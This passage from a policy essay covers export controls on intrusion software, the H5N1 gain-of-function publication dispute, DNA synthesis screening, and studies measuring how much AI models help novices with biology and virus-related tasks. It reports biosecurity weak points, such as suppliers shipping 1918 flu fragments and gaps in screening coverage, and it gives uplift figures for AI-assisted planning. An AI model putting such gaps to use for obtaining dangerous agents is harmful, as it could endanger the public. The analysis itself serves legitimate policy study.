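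Under the proposal, exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. It named penetration-testing products as an example of what 4.D.4 covered, and it counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities as controlled technology. Officials would presume that a licence should be refused for any item that had or supported a rootkit or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw still unknown to the vendor. They could also ask applicants for parts of their source code. They would look favourably on applications to export to most American subsidiaries, to business partners in allied countries, or to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The department therefore already planned to consider who the customer was, but only after an exporter had applied.

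US export controls also cover foreign nationals working inside the country, so a security company would have needed a licence before some of its own engineers could work on its products.

The department received almost 300 comments. As it later summarised them in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), they made three main points:

- The entries were too broad and did not accurately describe the items that governments wanted to control.
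- Licensing would burden legitimate transactions that improve security.
- The control on know-how for developing intrusion software could cripple legitimate research.

Commenters gave examples, and Lichtenbaum and colleagues record some of them. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might have to wait for a licence before warning the company. The victim of an attack might need one before sending an infected machine to a specialist abroad.

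Because published information was excluded from the controls, a researcher could have posted the details of a flaw online, where criminals could also read them, without a licence, but might have needed one to tell only the company that could fix it. The exclusion was meant to protect open science, but it made the more dangerous way to disclose a flaw easier. Rapid7 pointed out that this was already true of exploits that used encryption, since the old encryption rules let researchers report them without a licence only by making them public.

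The department published 32 answers to common questions to calm the industry, but they prompted more complaints. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote to industry groups that the United States would not adopt the intrusion software controls and would ask Wassenaar to delete them. The other members, which by then had the text in their own laws, did not agree. In December 2016 they rejected even a narrower wording.

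Their experience is some evidence that the critics overstated the danger. Europe applied the 2013 text for three years without bringing its security industry to a halt, perhaps because officials read it narrowly. In Britain, for example, an exporter could ask for a ruling on a product, and officials considered what its designers had intended. The rules still did some harm. In July 2015 a British researcher left the details of his exploits out of an academic paper for fear of breaking them, iTnews reported. Researchers elsewhere may have done the same without saying so.

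### Who, for whom and why

In December 2017 Wassenaar's members agreed to three changes.

- "Command and control" replaced "operation" and "communication with" in the entries for equipment and software, since many harmless programs might communicate with intrusion software.
- The controls on technology no longer applied to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
- Software that only delivers updates approved by a system's owner or administrator fell outside 4.D.4, provided that it does not turn the updated program into intrusion software or a tool for controlling it.

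Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American delegation, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that under the old text, export paperwork could have delayed the response to an attack like the WannaCry worm for days or weeks. Defenders taking down a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, would have needed licences to share the attackers' control software across a border.

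The second change exempted exports for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. This was a new kind of rule because it depended on who received the export and why. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can fix it. Incident response is defined similarly. If two people sent the same file abroad, only the one who sent it to a repair team for repair would be exempt. The definition of intrusion software, which had drawn much of the criticism, did not change.

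The United States finally adopted the controls in October 2021, and extended the same approach to the products themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security created License Exception ACE, short for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send the listed items to most of the world without applying. Setting aside some narrower provisions, an exporter still needs a licence in four situations:

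- The destination is under a near-total embargo, like Cuba or Iran.
- The customer is a government body, or someone acting for one, in a longer list of countries that includes China and Russia.
- The customer is a private one in a country of particular concern, such as China. American subsidiaries, banks, insurers and hospitals are exempt from this restriction, and so is work on vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
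- The exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's authorisation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance, *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), gives the example of an American specialist who plans to train a business partner's security staff in one of the countries of concern. The training needs no licence until the partner mentions that a few local officials, perhaps with their technical consultants, have been invited. The software and the lessons are the same in both cases. Under the guidance, exporters should consider who is receiving any training, why, what they will be given and what they will do with it.

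The department expected the whole rule to produce about 170 extra licence applications a year, only about 50 of them for the new intrusion software entries. These are rough estimates from general trade figures, but they suggest a far lighter burden than under the 2015 plan. Campaigners had asked for a similar approach during the dispute over that plan. In its submission, Privacy International called for controls that considered the developer's intent, the end use and the end user, with exceptions for research.

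Technical definitions still matter in borderline cases, sometimes with strange results. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts that much penetration-testing software is specially designed to deliver and command intrusion software, which would seem to put it in the new category. But a product that also has working encryption of the kind on the control list stays in the old encryption category and follows those rules. Some programs are both intrusion software and a means of controlling other intrusion software, close to the case Just Security had raised. The guidance treats them as intrusion software, so they need no licence under the new entries.

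### What happened to the spyware trade

Pyetranker (2015) predicted in *An Umbrella in a Hurricane* that the 2013 amendment was "likely doomed to irrelevance". Wassenaar could not bind its members, and nothing stopped one country from approving a sale that another had refused. Governments and companies both had money to gain from exports, and software crosses borders easily.

Too little data is public to test this properly. The best figures come from the European Union, where the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) covers exports in 2024. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance products that year. Of these, 233 were for telephone and network interception systems and only 18 were for intrusion software. The European Commission reports that governments issued 330 licences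 for cyber-surveillance items in 2023 and refused 20. The number of licences was about the same in 2024, and refusals appeared to fall.

Governments do sometimes refuse applications, so "irrelevance" is a little too strong. But we can't tell from the figures how many sales the controls prevented. Eighteen applications could mean that few European companies now sell spyware to foreign governments, or that they sell it through subsidiaries elsewhere. The count also leaves out the value of each contract, which can be millions or very little. Human Rights Watch (2026) complains that the Commission and member states cite trade secrets and national security to withhold much of the detail that would settle such questions.

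Evidence about the companies themselves is more discouraging. CyberInsider's *Global spyware industry thriving despite sanctions and exposure* reports research by the security firm Sekoia, which found that vendors adapted by restructuring, setting up offshore entities and working through intermediaries. Predator, phone spyware sold by the Intellexa group, was still operating in 2025, two years after the United States imposed sanctions. Some of the servers behind it belonged to a company in the Czech Republic, a member of both Wassenaar and the EU. Customers still needed a vendor, as Anderson had said, but the vendor could move to another country or change its name. A few European governments and the United States also bought or tolerated such products, which is unlikely to have helped control them.

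A vendor can also get round the controls by hosting the spyware on its own servers, so that the customer uses it without downloading anything. In WorldECR's *Cloud-based spyware poses export control challenge, experts warn* (2025), researchers at SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, warn that states disagree about when this counts as an export. Under American guidance, a tester who runs a tool from a server in the United States has not exported it. This is awkward because hosting gives a spyware vendor the same control over access that the developer of a hosted AI model has, and the vendor could be required to use that control.

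The controls remain in force, and governments have added to them. SIPRI counts five categories of cyber-surveillance tools that Wassenaar and the EU have put on their lists since 2012, and the EU rewrote its export regulation in 2021 partly to strengthen controls on such tools. The Commission planned to begin evaluating that regulation in September 2026. The Pall Mall Process is an international effort to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools, and states that support its code of practice have made commitments on export licensing. SIPRI (2026) examines how they could carry out these commitments, with a section on checking the end user and the end use.

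These checks spare defenders much of the trouble that a purely technical definition caused, but they work only if the seller knows the customer. Rapid7 can find out who is buying the commercial version of Metasploit. The 2021 rule does not cover the free version, because it is published, and nobody has to ask who downloads it.

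## Withholding the method: gain-of-function research

In December 2011 an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to publish two studies of bird flu without their methods. Both research groups had made the virus spread more easily between mammals, and the board feared that someone would copy the experiments. It wanted the public to be able to read the findings, but only selected scientists to see the full text. Unlike spyware, the studies had no vendor to license or customer to check, and the danger came from the text itself, which other laboratories might follow.

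Broadly defined, gain-of-function research is any experiment that gives an organism a new trait or strengthens an existing one. Most of it is uncontroversial. Vaccine makers, for example, adapt flu viruses to grow well in eggs. The policy dispute concerns the small share of experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or escape vaccines and drugs. Supporters say this work shows which natural strains to watch and helps researchers design vaccines. Critics reply that an accident or a copycat could start a pandemic.

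Governments can intervene at three points:

- **General methods**, such as the standard techniques for altering genes, which thousands of laboratories use every day.
- **The result of a particular experiment**, meaning the knowledge that a certain change to a certain pathogen has a certain effect, and how the researchers achieved it.
- **Physical material**, such as samples of a pathogen or the DNA from which someone could build one.

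American rules on research methods are meant to ensure safety rather than secrecy. Institutions that take money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, must follow its guidelines if they work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The guidelines therefore apply to a technique, even when the organism is harmless. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed basing them on hazard instead, which would also cover unmodified microbes that cause disease in humans. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates materials, and requires laboratories to register before they hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

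Under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, the results of "fundamental research" (roughly, the basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish) should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government should classify them. Export law has a matching exclusion for fundamental research. Neither the directive nor the exclusion provides for what the advisory board had in mind, a paper that flu specialists in dozens of countries may read but the public may not.

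### The H5N1 papers

By 2011 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison wanted to know whether that could change. With NIH funding, each group produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use because flu affects them much as it affects people. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

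The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government but has no power over journals. It recommended that both papers report their general conclusions and omit the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The journals were willing to consider this if the government found a way to get the details to scientists who needed them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

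Nobody could say who would hold the full text. The US government had no system for controlling access to it, and it would have been awkward for one country to decide which foreign health ministries could read about a threat to all of them. Some of the countries with the most human cases were also supplying virus samples to the rest of the world. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, 22 people, many of them flu specialists, concluded that nobody could set up a workable system in time. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

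Sharing the details was also a problem, because any of the well over a hundred national laboratories in the WHO's surveillance network might have needed them to recognise a dangerous strain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 140 laboratories received the text and each had an independent one-in-200 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year would be about 50 per cent. The method was no longer fully secret anyway, as Fouchier had described his work at a conference and reviewers and officials had read the manuscripts.

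Restricting the text would also have changed its legal position, because the American exclusion for published information might not have covered a text sent only to chosen foreigners. Sending it privately to foreign health laboratories could therefore have required more paperwork than publishing it. Rapid7 later raised the same problem about reports of software flaws.

In March the board looked at revised manuscripts and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, contrary to what many people had assumed. The board also thought the details would not immediately enable misuse and could help surveillance. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication.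 *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Withholding a method can sometimes work. In 2013 Californian researchers reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against it. The sequence was published after later studies found that an existing antitoxin worked. Withholding it was practical because few people needed it in the meantime and the condition for releasing it was obvious. The flu papers were much harder to restrict because so many people had a good reason to read them and nobody could say when the danger would end. AI developers who leave some biological data out of a model's training are attempting another kind of withholding.

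### An export licence for a manuscript

The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as an export. Officials told him that he needed a licence to send the revised manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, because European rules on dual-use goods cover the know-how for producing certain pathogens as well as the pathogens themselves. He applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012, but Erasmus went to court to establish that he had never needed one.

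The regulation exempts information already in the public domain. It also exempts basic scientific research, which it defines as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". In September 2013 a district court ruled that neither exemption applied. The judges thought Fouchier had pursued a practical aim, because he had set out to find how the virus could become transmissible through the air. Erasmus pointed out that Fouchier's techniques were already public. The court answered that he had made his own choices in using them and had arrived at something new.

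The court's distinction between components and an application is sensible but hard to apply. Most experimental papers combine public techniques in a new way, and many have some practical aim. On the court's reasoning, a virologist working on a listed pathogen might need permission to publish almost any worthwhile paper. American rules avoid this problem, at least for unclassified civilian work, because they generally count research as published once the author submits it for open publication.

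In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a manuscript can need an export licence. The licence had made little difference, since the government granted it and everyone could read the paper two months later.

### From listed pathogens to expected results

A dispute over publishing a finished manuscript comes late, because the researchers and their colleagues already know the results. Since 2012, the US government has mostly intervened earlier, when scientists apply for funding. The drawback is that someone has to predict what an experiment will produce.

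| Measure | What brings research under it | Attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | One of 15 listed agents, plus one of seven kinds of effect | Agent and expected result |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Influenza, SARS or MERS viruses that the work might make more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Agent and expected result |
| Review framework, 2017 | A likely pandemic pathogen, made more transmissible or virulent | Expected result |
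| Policy of May 2024 | Either a longer list of agents plus certain effects, or a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential | Agent and expected result in one category, expected result in the other |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Dangerous enhancement of any infectious agent or toxin; some research abroad | Expected result, and place |
| Policy of July 2026 | Any biological agent, plus one of seven outcomes and serious consequences; some research abroad | Expected result, and place or partner |

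None of these measures applies to an experimental technique as such. The 2012 policy includes categories of experiment, but it defines them by their effects. A list of agents is easy to apply because a laboratory knows which microbes it holds, but the list must be kept up to date. The 15 agents did not include the SARS coronavirus, which had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003.

The 2014 pause followed several accidents at federal laboratories, including one that exposed staff to anthrax. The government stopped new funding for work on the three groups of viruses and asked researchers already working on them to stop voluntarily. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing individual projects. Funding agencies such as NIH then had to refer a project to a departmental panel if they could reasonably expect the work to create, transfer or use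 an enhanced pandemic pathogen.

Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the policies, reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The magazine also says that NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause, and that the panel never vetted those experiments. NIH officials have maintained that the work did not meet the policy's definition. Part of the dispute is about what anyone could have expected the experiments to produce. That is difficult to settle after the fact, and it gives a funder some room to decide that its own grants are safe.

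The May 2024 policy was meant to bring these rules together, and universities had a year to prepare before it took effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had already drawn up plans to comply with the 2024 policy when NIH withdrew its notice on how to do so.

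The replacement came out in July 2026. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes it as shifting the focus from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. The policy itself, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that seeks one of these outcomes, or runs a substantial risk of producing one, cannot receive federal funding if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences".

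Research that merely could produce such an outcome goes to a single independent review body. An agency may fund it only after a review meant to ensure that it stays outside the banned category. Under the 2017 system, the funder decided which of its own projects to refer. Now the researcher makes the first judgement in writing, the institution certifies it, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the applications in which researchers reported no concern. If a case is missed, the institution can lose its funding and be barred from federal life-sciences money for up to five years.

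The test still depends on a forecast. The policy counts an outcome as possible if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and honest experts may well disagree about that. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions, cites Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight. He thinks the new rules could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, sees them as an attempt to chill infectious-disease research in general.

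There is already some evidence of overreach. 虎嗅网 reports that officials paused 40 projects in 2025 under the executive order, and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Resistance to treatment is on the list of outcomes, which may explain why so many were paused, but drug-resistant tuberculosis is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects on hold until the agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body. The policy allowed 90 days for the review body and 120 days for the guidance, and the later deadline passed in mid-November 2026. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees.

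The policy also distinguishes designing a biological agent from building one. Purely computational research is not prohibited, even when it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. Once a researcher proposes to make the designed agent, the ordinary rules apply. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, an approach that Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts with an outright ban. The distinction between design and building follows almost exactly the old assumption that components can be open while applications are controlled. It is safe as long as building the agent remains difficult and someone can refuse to supply the material.

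Even at its strictest, the policy controls only what the federal government pays for. Stopping all such research would take new legislation, according to a footnote in the policy. Universities that receive federal life-sciences money must report similar work paid for by others, but a private laboratory with no federal money is only encouraged to follow the rules. Fifteen years after the flu papers, the government still leaves publication decisions largely to journals, suggesting that editors "could consider" reviewing such manuscripts more strictly.

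### Screening orders for DNA

Access to materials can be controlled without keeping methods secret. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that a laboratory could obtain a virus without having a sample of it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how private firms began to respond and, by the mid-2000s, had developed screening software that DNA suppliers could use voluntarily.

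Suppliers that screen orders for synthetic DNA verify who the customer is and whether the order makes sense for them. They also run the ordered sequence through software that looks for "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A specialist normally examines any match, because harmless and dangerous organisms share a lot of DNA. The supplier may also ask the customer what the order is for. It can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

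The US government made this practice a condition of funding in 2024. According to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness office, scientists with federal life-sciences grants were to buy synthetic DNA and the machines that make it only from suppliers that followed the framework. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers could choose their own screening software and were to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code. The May 2025 executive order called for this framework to be replaced too, and the replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

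NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, sets out the main changes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who is buying, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers largely vouched for themselves. Now NIST will test them and the screening services with mock attacks, and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

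Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, are a harder case because the buyer may never order DNA from a supplier again. The new policy requires these machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline, but it applies only to new machines. Gronvall notes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) that many older machines are already in use, and that manufacturers may offer to exchange them or buy them back but do not have to.

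Tests suggest that the screening software is better than its coverage. In a test made public in 2024, MIT researchers, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered pieces of the 1918 flu virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The pieces were harmless as supplied, and the test took place before the new policy, but it showed that voluntary screening did little to stop a buyer. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports that two of four recently updated tools reliably detected altered sequences in pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, and that upgrades improved the other two.

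Screening tools help only if suppliers use them. The new policy binds recipients of federal life-sciences money, so a company, a private laboratory or an individual can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, also in 王's report, worries that each supplier sees only its own part of what a customer buys. The same report raises doubts about whether NIST will have enough money for all this work.

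Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, give a funder's targets for 2030: more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90 per cent correctly identifying sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want public information to be uncertain enough that a malicious buyer can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. A little withholding is therefore useful even here. Withholding a weak supplier's name for a few months while it fixes its procedures is much easier than keeping a scientific result from the people who need it.

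Legislation could close the domestic gap. In June 2026, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* announced an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening, signed by DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The signatories worried that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons. Bills are pending in both chambers. One, described in AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, would cover suppliers selling to American customers and add audits and adversarial tests. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that such a requirement could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

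In the cost model from the opening section, redaction is meant to keep A, the cost of assembly, from falling, since a copycat has to work out the missing steps. DNA screening raises P, the cost of obtaining the components, even if every relevant paper is public. It checks the ordered molecule, whether the customer got the idea from a journal, a textbook or an AI model. Screening is limited because, as Gronvall points out, scientists have many ways of altering DNA without ordering it from scratch. The need for laboratory skill is another barrier, but screening does nothing to preserve it.

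### When the controls catch the testers

Export rules on biological know-how were written to stop the spread of weapons, but they can also hinder people trying to prevent an attack. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) makes this argument about the tests that AI companies run to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the best specialists are foreign nationals, and the "deemed export" rule, which would have caught security companies' own engineers in 2015, applies to them even in an office in San Francisco.

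The burden depends on which rules apply. The Commerce Department's regulations let companies share some biological technology without a licence if the recipients are nationals of one of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials. The State Department's arms regulations cover agents designed or modified for military use and require authorisation for almost any foreign recipient, including British and Canadian ones. An initial authorisation can take a month or more, but companies often want to finish their tests within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that a company in a hurry will use only American testers or test less.

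They do not say how many tests companies delayed or dropped. Their best evidence is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among the obstacles to safety testing and asked for general authorisations. OpenAI has an interest in needing fewer licences, but the legal problem looks real. They propose clearer guidance and a narrow exemption for approved organisations that screen staff, keep records and undergo audits. This would resemble the 2017 Wassenaar exemption for people who report or repair software flaws. They want to keep the controls, because the fear of an unlicensed export also gives companies a reason to find out what their models can do before releasing them.

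The exclusion for published information is of limited help to AI companies. Confidential test results do not qualify for it, and Bloomfield and colleagues add that a model trained only on public data can combine it into something that no single source contains, which may count as new, controlled information. The Dutch district court reasoned similarly about Fouchier's manuscript, which used public techniques to reach a new result. But Fouchier's group spent years in a laboratory reaching that result, and the court had a finished paper to examine, whereas a model may produce its combination in a private conversation that no export official sees.

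## Skill as the barrier, and how much of it AI supplies

Someone who gets a dangerous method from a journal or an AI model still has to make it work. The case for open publication has probably depended on that difficulty more than on any licence or access check. Encryption code was an exception because it took little work to use. The flu papers have been free to read since 2012, and there is no public record of anyone using them to do harm. That may be because the experiments are hard to repeat. But very few people want to start a pandemic, so the history alone doesn't show how much protection the difficulty gave.

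### What a document leaves out

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge. By their definitions, which Physics Today quotes, tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, while explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols and so stored, copied and sent to strangers. People learn tacit knowledge through practice, usually alongside someone who already has it.

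MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who relied on judgement built up over years because their computer programs could not fully determine whether a new design would work. The two argued that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, a country might have to reinvent part of the craft even if it had kept every document.

Skill is one of many barriers to building a nuclear bomb. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945, but did not test its copy until 1949. Much of that time went into producing plutonium, so a lack of skill doesn't account for the whole delay. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists things a state needs besides the will to build a bomb, including nuclear fuel, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a huge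 construction project.

In a 1960s experiment, according to Nautilus, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design, but they were trained physicists and did not have to build the weapon.

Governments can control nuclear fuel, but biological threats start from naturally abundant material and need only common equipment, as Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). That leaves skill as one of the main obstacles. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing on past state and terrorist programmes, that money, equipment and documents were not enough without experienced teams and an organisation that let them share what they knew.

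The best-known failure was Aum Shinrikyo's, a rich Japanese cult with scientifically trained members. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993, but the bacteria belonged to a harmless vaccine strain and nobody died. Some of the cult's mistakes seem to have come from gaps in ordinary knowledge, which better advice might have filled. So its failure is good evidence that assembly was hard, but weaker evidence that a lack of tacit knowledge was the reason.

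### Kits, robots and bought-in steps

One objection is that this barrier was already weakening before AI chatbots became available. Companies sell kits that reduce common laboratory steps to following printed instructions, commercial services sequence DNA overnight, and videos show techniques that written methods leave out.

The control group of a recent trial provides good evidence for this. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks in a laboratory. Of the 76 who had the internet but no AI, 55 per cent learned to keep human cells healthy through several rounds of growth. Biologists usually learn this from a mentor, and the researchers had expected far fewer to learn it alone.

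Robots can replace some of the manual skill too. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write code for a robot that measures and mixes liquids. In three laboratory tests, scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, correctly assembled harmless-scale pieces of DNA.

 

A project can still be hard when each of its steps is easy. Only five of those 76 beginners completed all three of the trial's core tasks, although the organisers had supplied the materials, ready-made DNA and a sequencing service that returned results within a day. Someone still has to notice that a step has failed and work out why. Someone who buys in a step needs less skill but depends on a supplier, who can refuse the order. In the cost model, buying in a step moves part of A, the cost of assembly, into P, the cost of obtaining the components.

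The objection still seems right about individual steps. It also means a fair test has to compare AI with everything else a beginner can now use, including the videos.

### Written plans

Studies of AI uplift measure different things. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing figures from written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work. It recommends that future studies measure planning, troubleshooting and physical execution separately.

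The largest gains are on tasks that don't involve lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each under one condition. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

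AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The headline figure of 4.16 times (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, which makes the gain look somewhat larger than the percentages do. Nearly 90 per cent of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

AI made no clear difference on one of the eight problem sets, a virology design exercise in which the internet group scored 58 per cent and the AI group 53 per cent. Everyone attempting it received the key published paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, since participants no longer had to search for the paper. If so, part of what AI supplies is the ability to find the right published component, but an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models make the result less reliable.

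The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar result for writing laboratory instructions. Non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with those using the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9). That could mean the success rate rose from 10 to 34 per cent, or from 50 to 82 per cent. The institute checked some AI-written plans in a laboratory, which makes its scoring more credible, but someone must still be able to carry out a feasible plan.

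Later models have improved at planning but are still not reliable. In Anthropic's virology planning trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, participants' plans averaged 4.3 critical failures and none was complete, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the results. The average was 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, so progress between models was uneven.

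Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial by an AI developer in November. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either Reflection's Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave material help, though it acknowledged the small sample and a significant outlier. That conclusion is too strong, because comparing two models can show whether one is more helpful than the other, but not whether either is more helpful than a search engine.

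### Troubleshooting and the virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments. Experts scored about 22 per cent on questions they had not seen before, using any resources except AI and their colleagues. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. Mythos Preview later scored 57 per cent. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it.

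AISI found the same pattern on its own troubleshooting questions. Every leading model it tested outscored the human experts, the best by almost 90 per cent. By mid-2025, models were also beating experts on questions that included photographs like those a confused beginner might take.

These scores are impressive, but they don't measure uplift, which is the difference AI makes to a person, because the models were tested alone, with no person and no comparison group. The questions also leave out part of what a beginner would have to do. An expert has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms, while a beginner with a cloudy flask may not know that anything is wrong. The virology test also supplies a list of statements from which to pick the correct ones.

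Novices using a model also perform worse than the model can alone. On a related test of molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49 per cent, while novices with access to several models scored 25 per cent. Novices have to decide which answers to trust, and they often lack the knowledge to judge.

Low scores were more useful to regulators and developers, because a model that did worse than experts on a question test was unlikely to give beginners expert help. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that developers used to rely on low scores to help rule out danger. Models now beat the experts on most of these tests, so developers have lost that reassurance, and only harder and slower studies can replace it.

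### At the laboratory bench

In a Los Alamos pilot study, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people in the AI group succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one in the internet-only group.

With groups this small, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group, but the successes it describes add up to two. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's results show what beginners can do alone. While preparing the study, the researchers found that an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly told people to press a red button that their machines didn't have.

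The trial by Hong and colleagues is much stronger evidence. It ran from June to August 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety filters switched off. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people who scored the results did not know who had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

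| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
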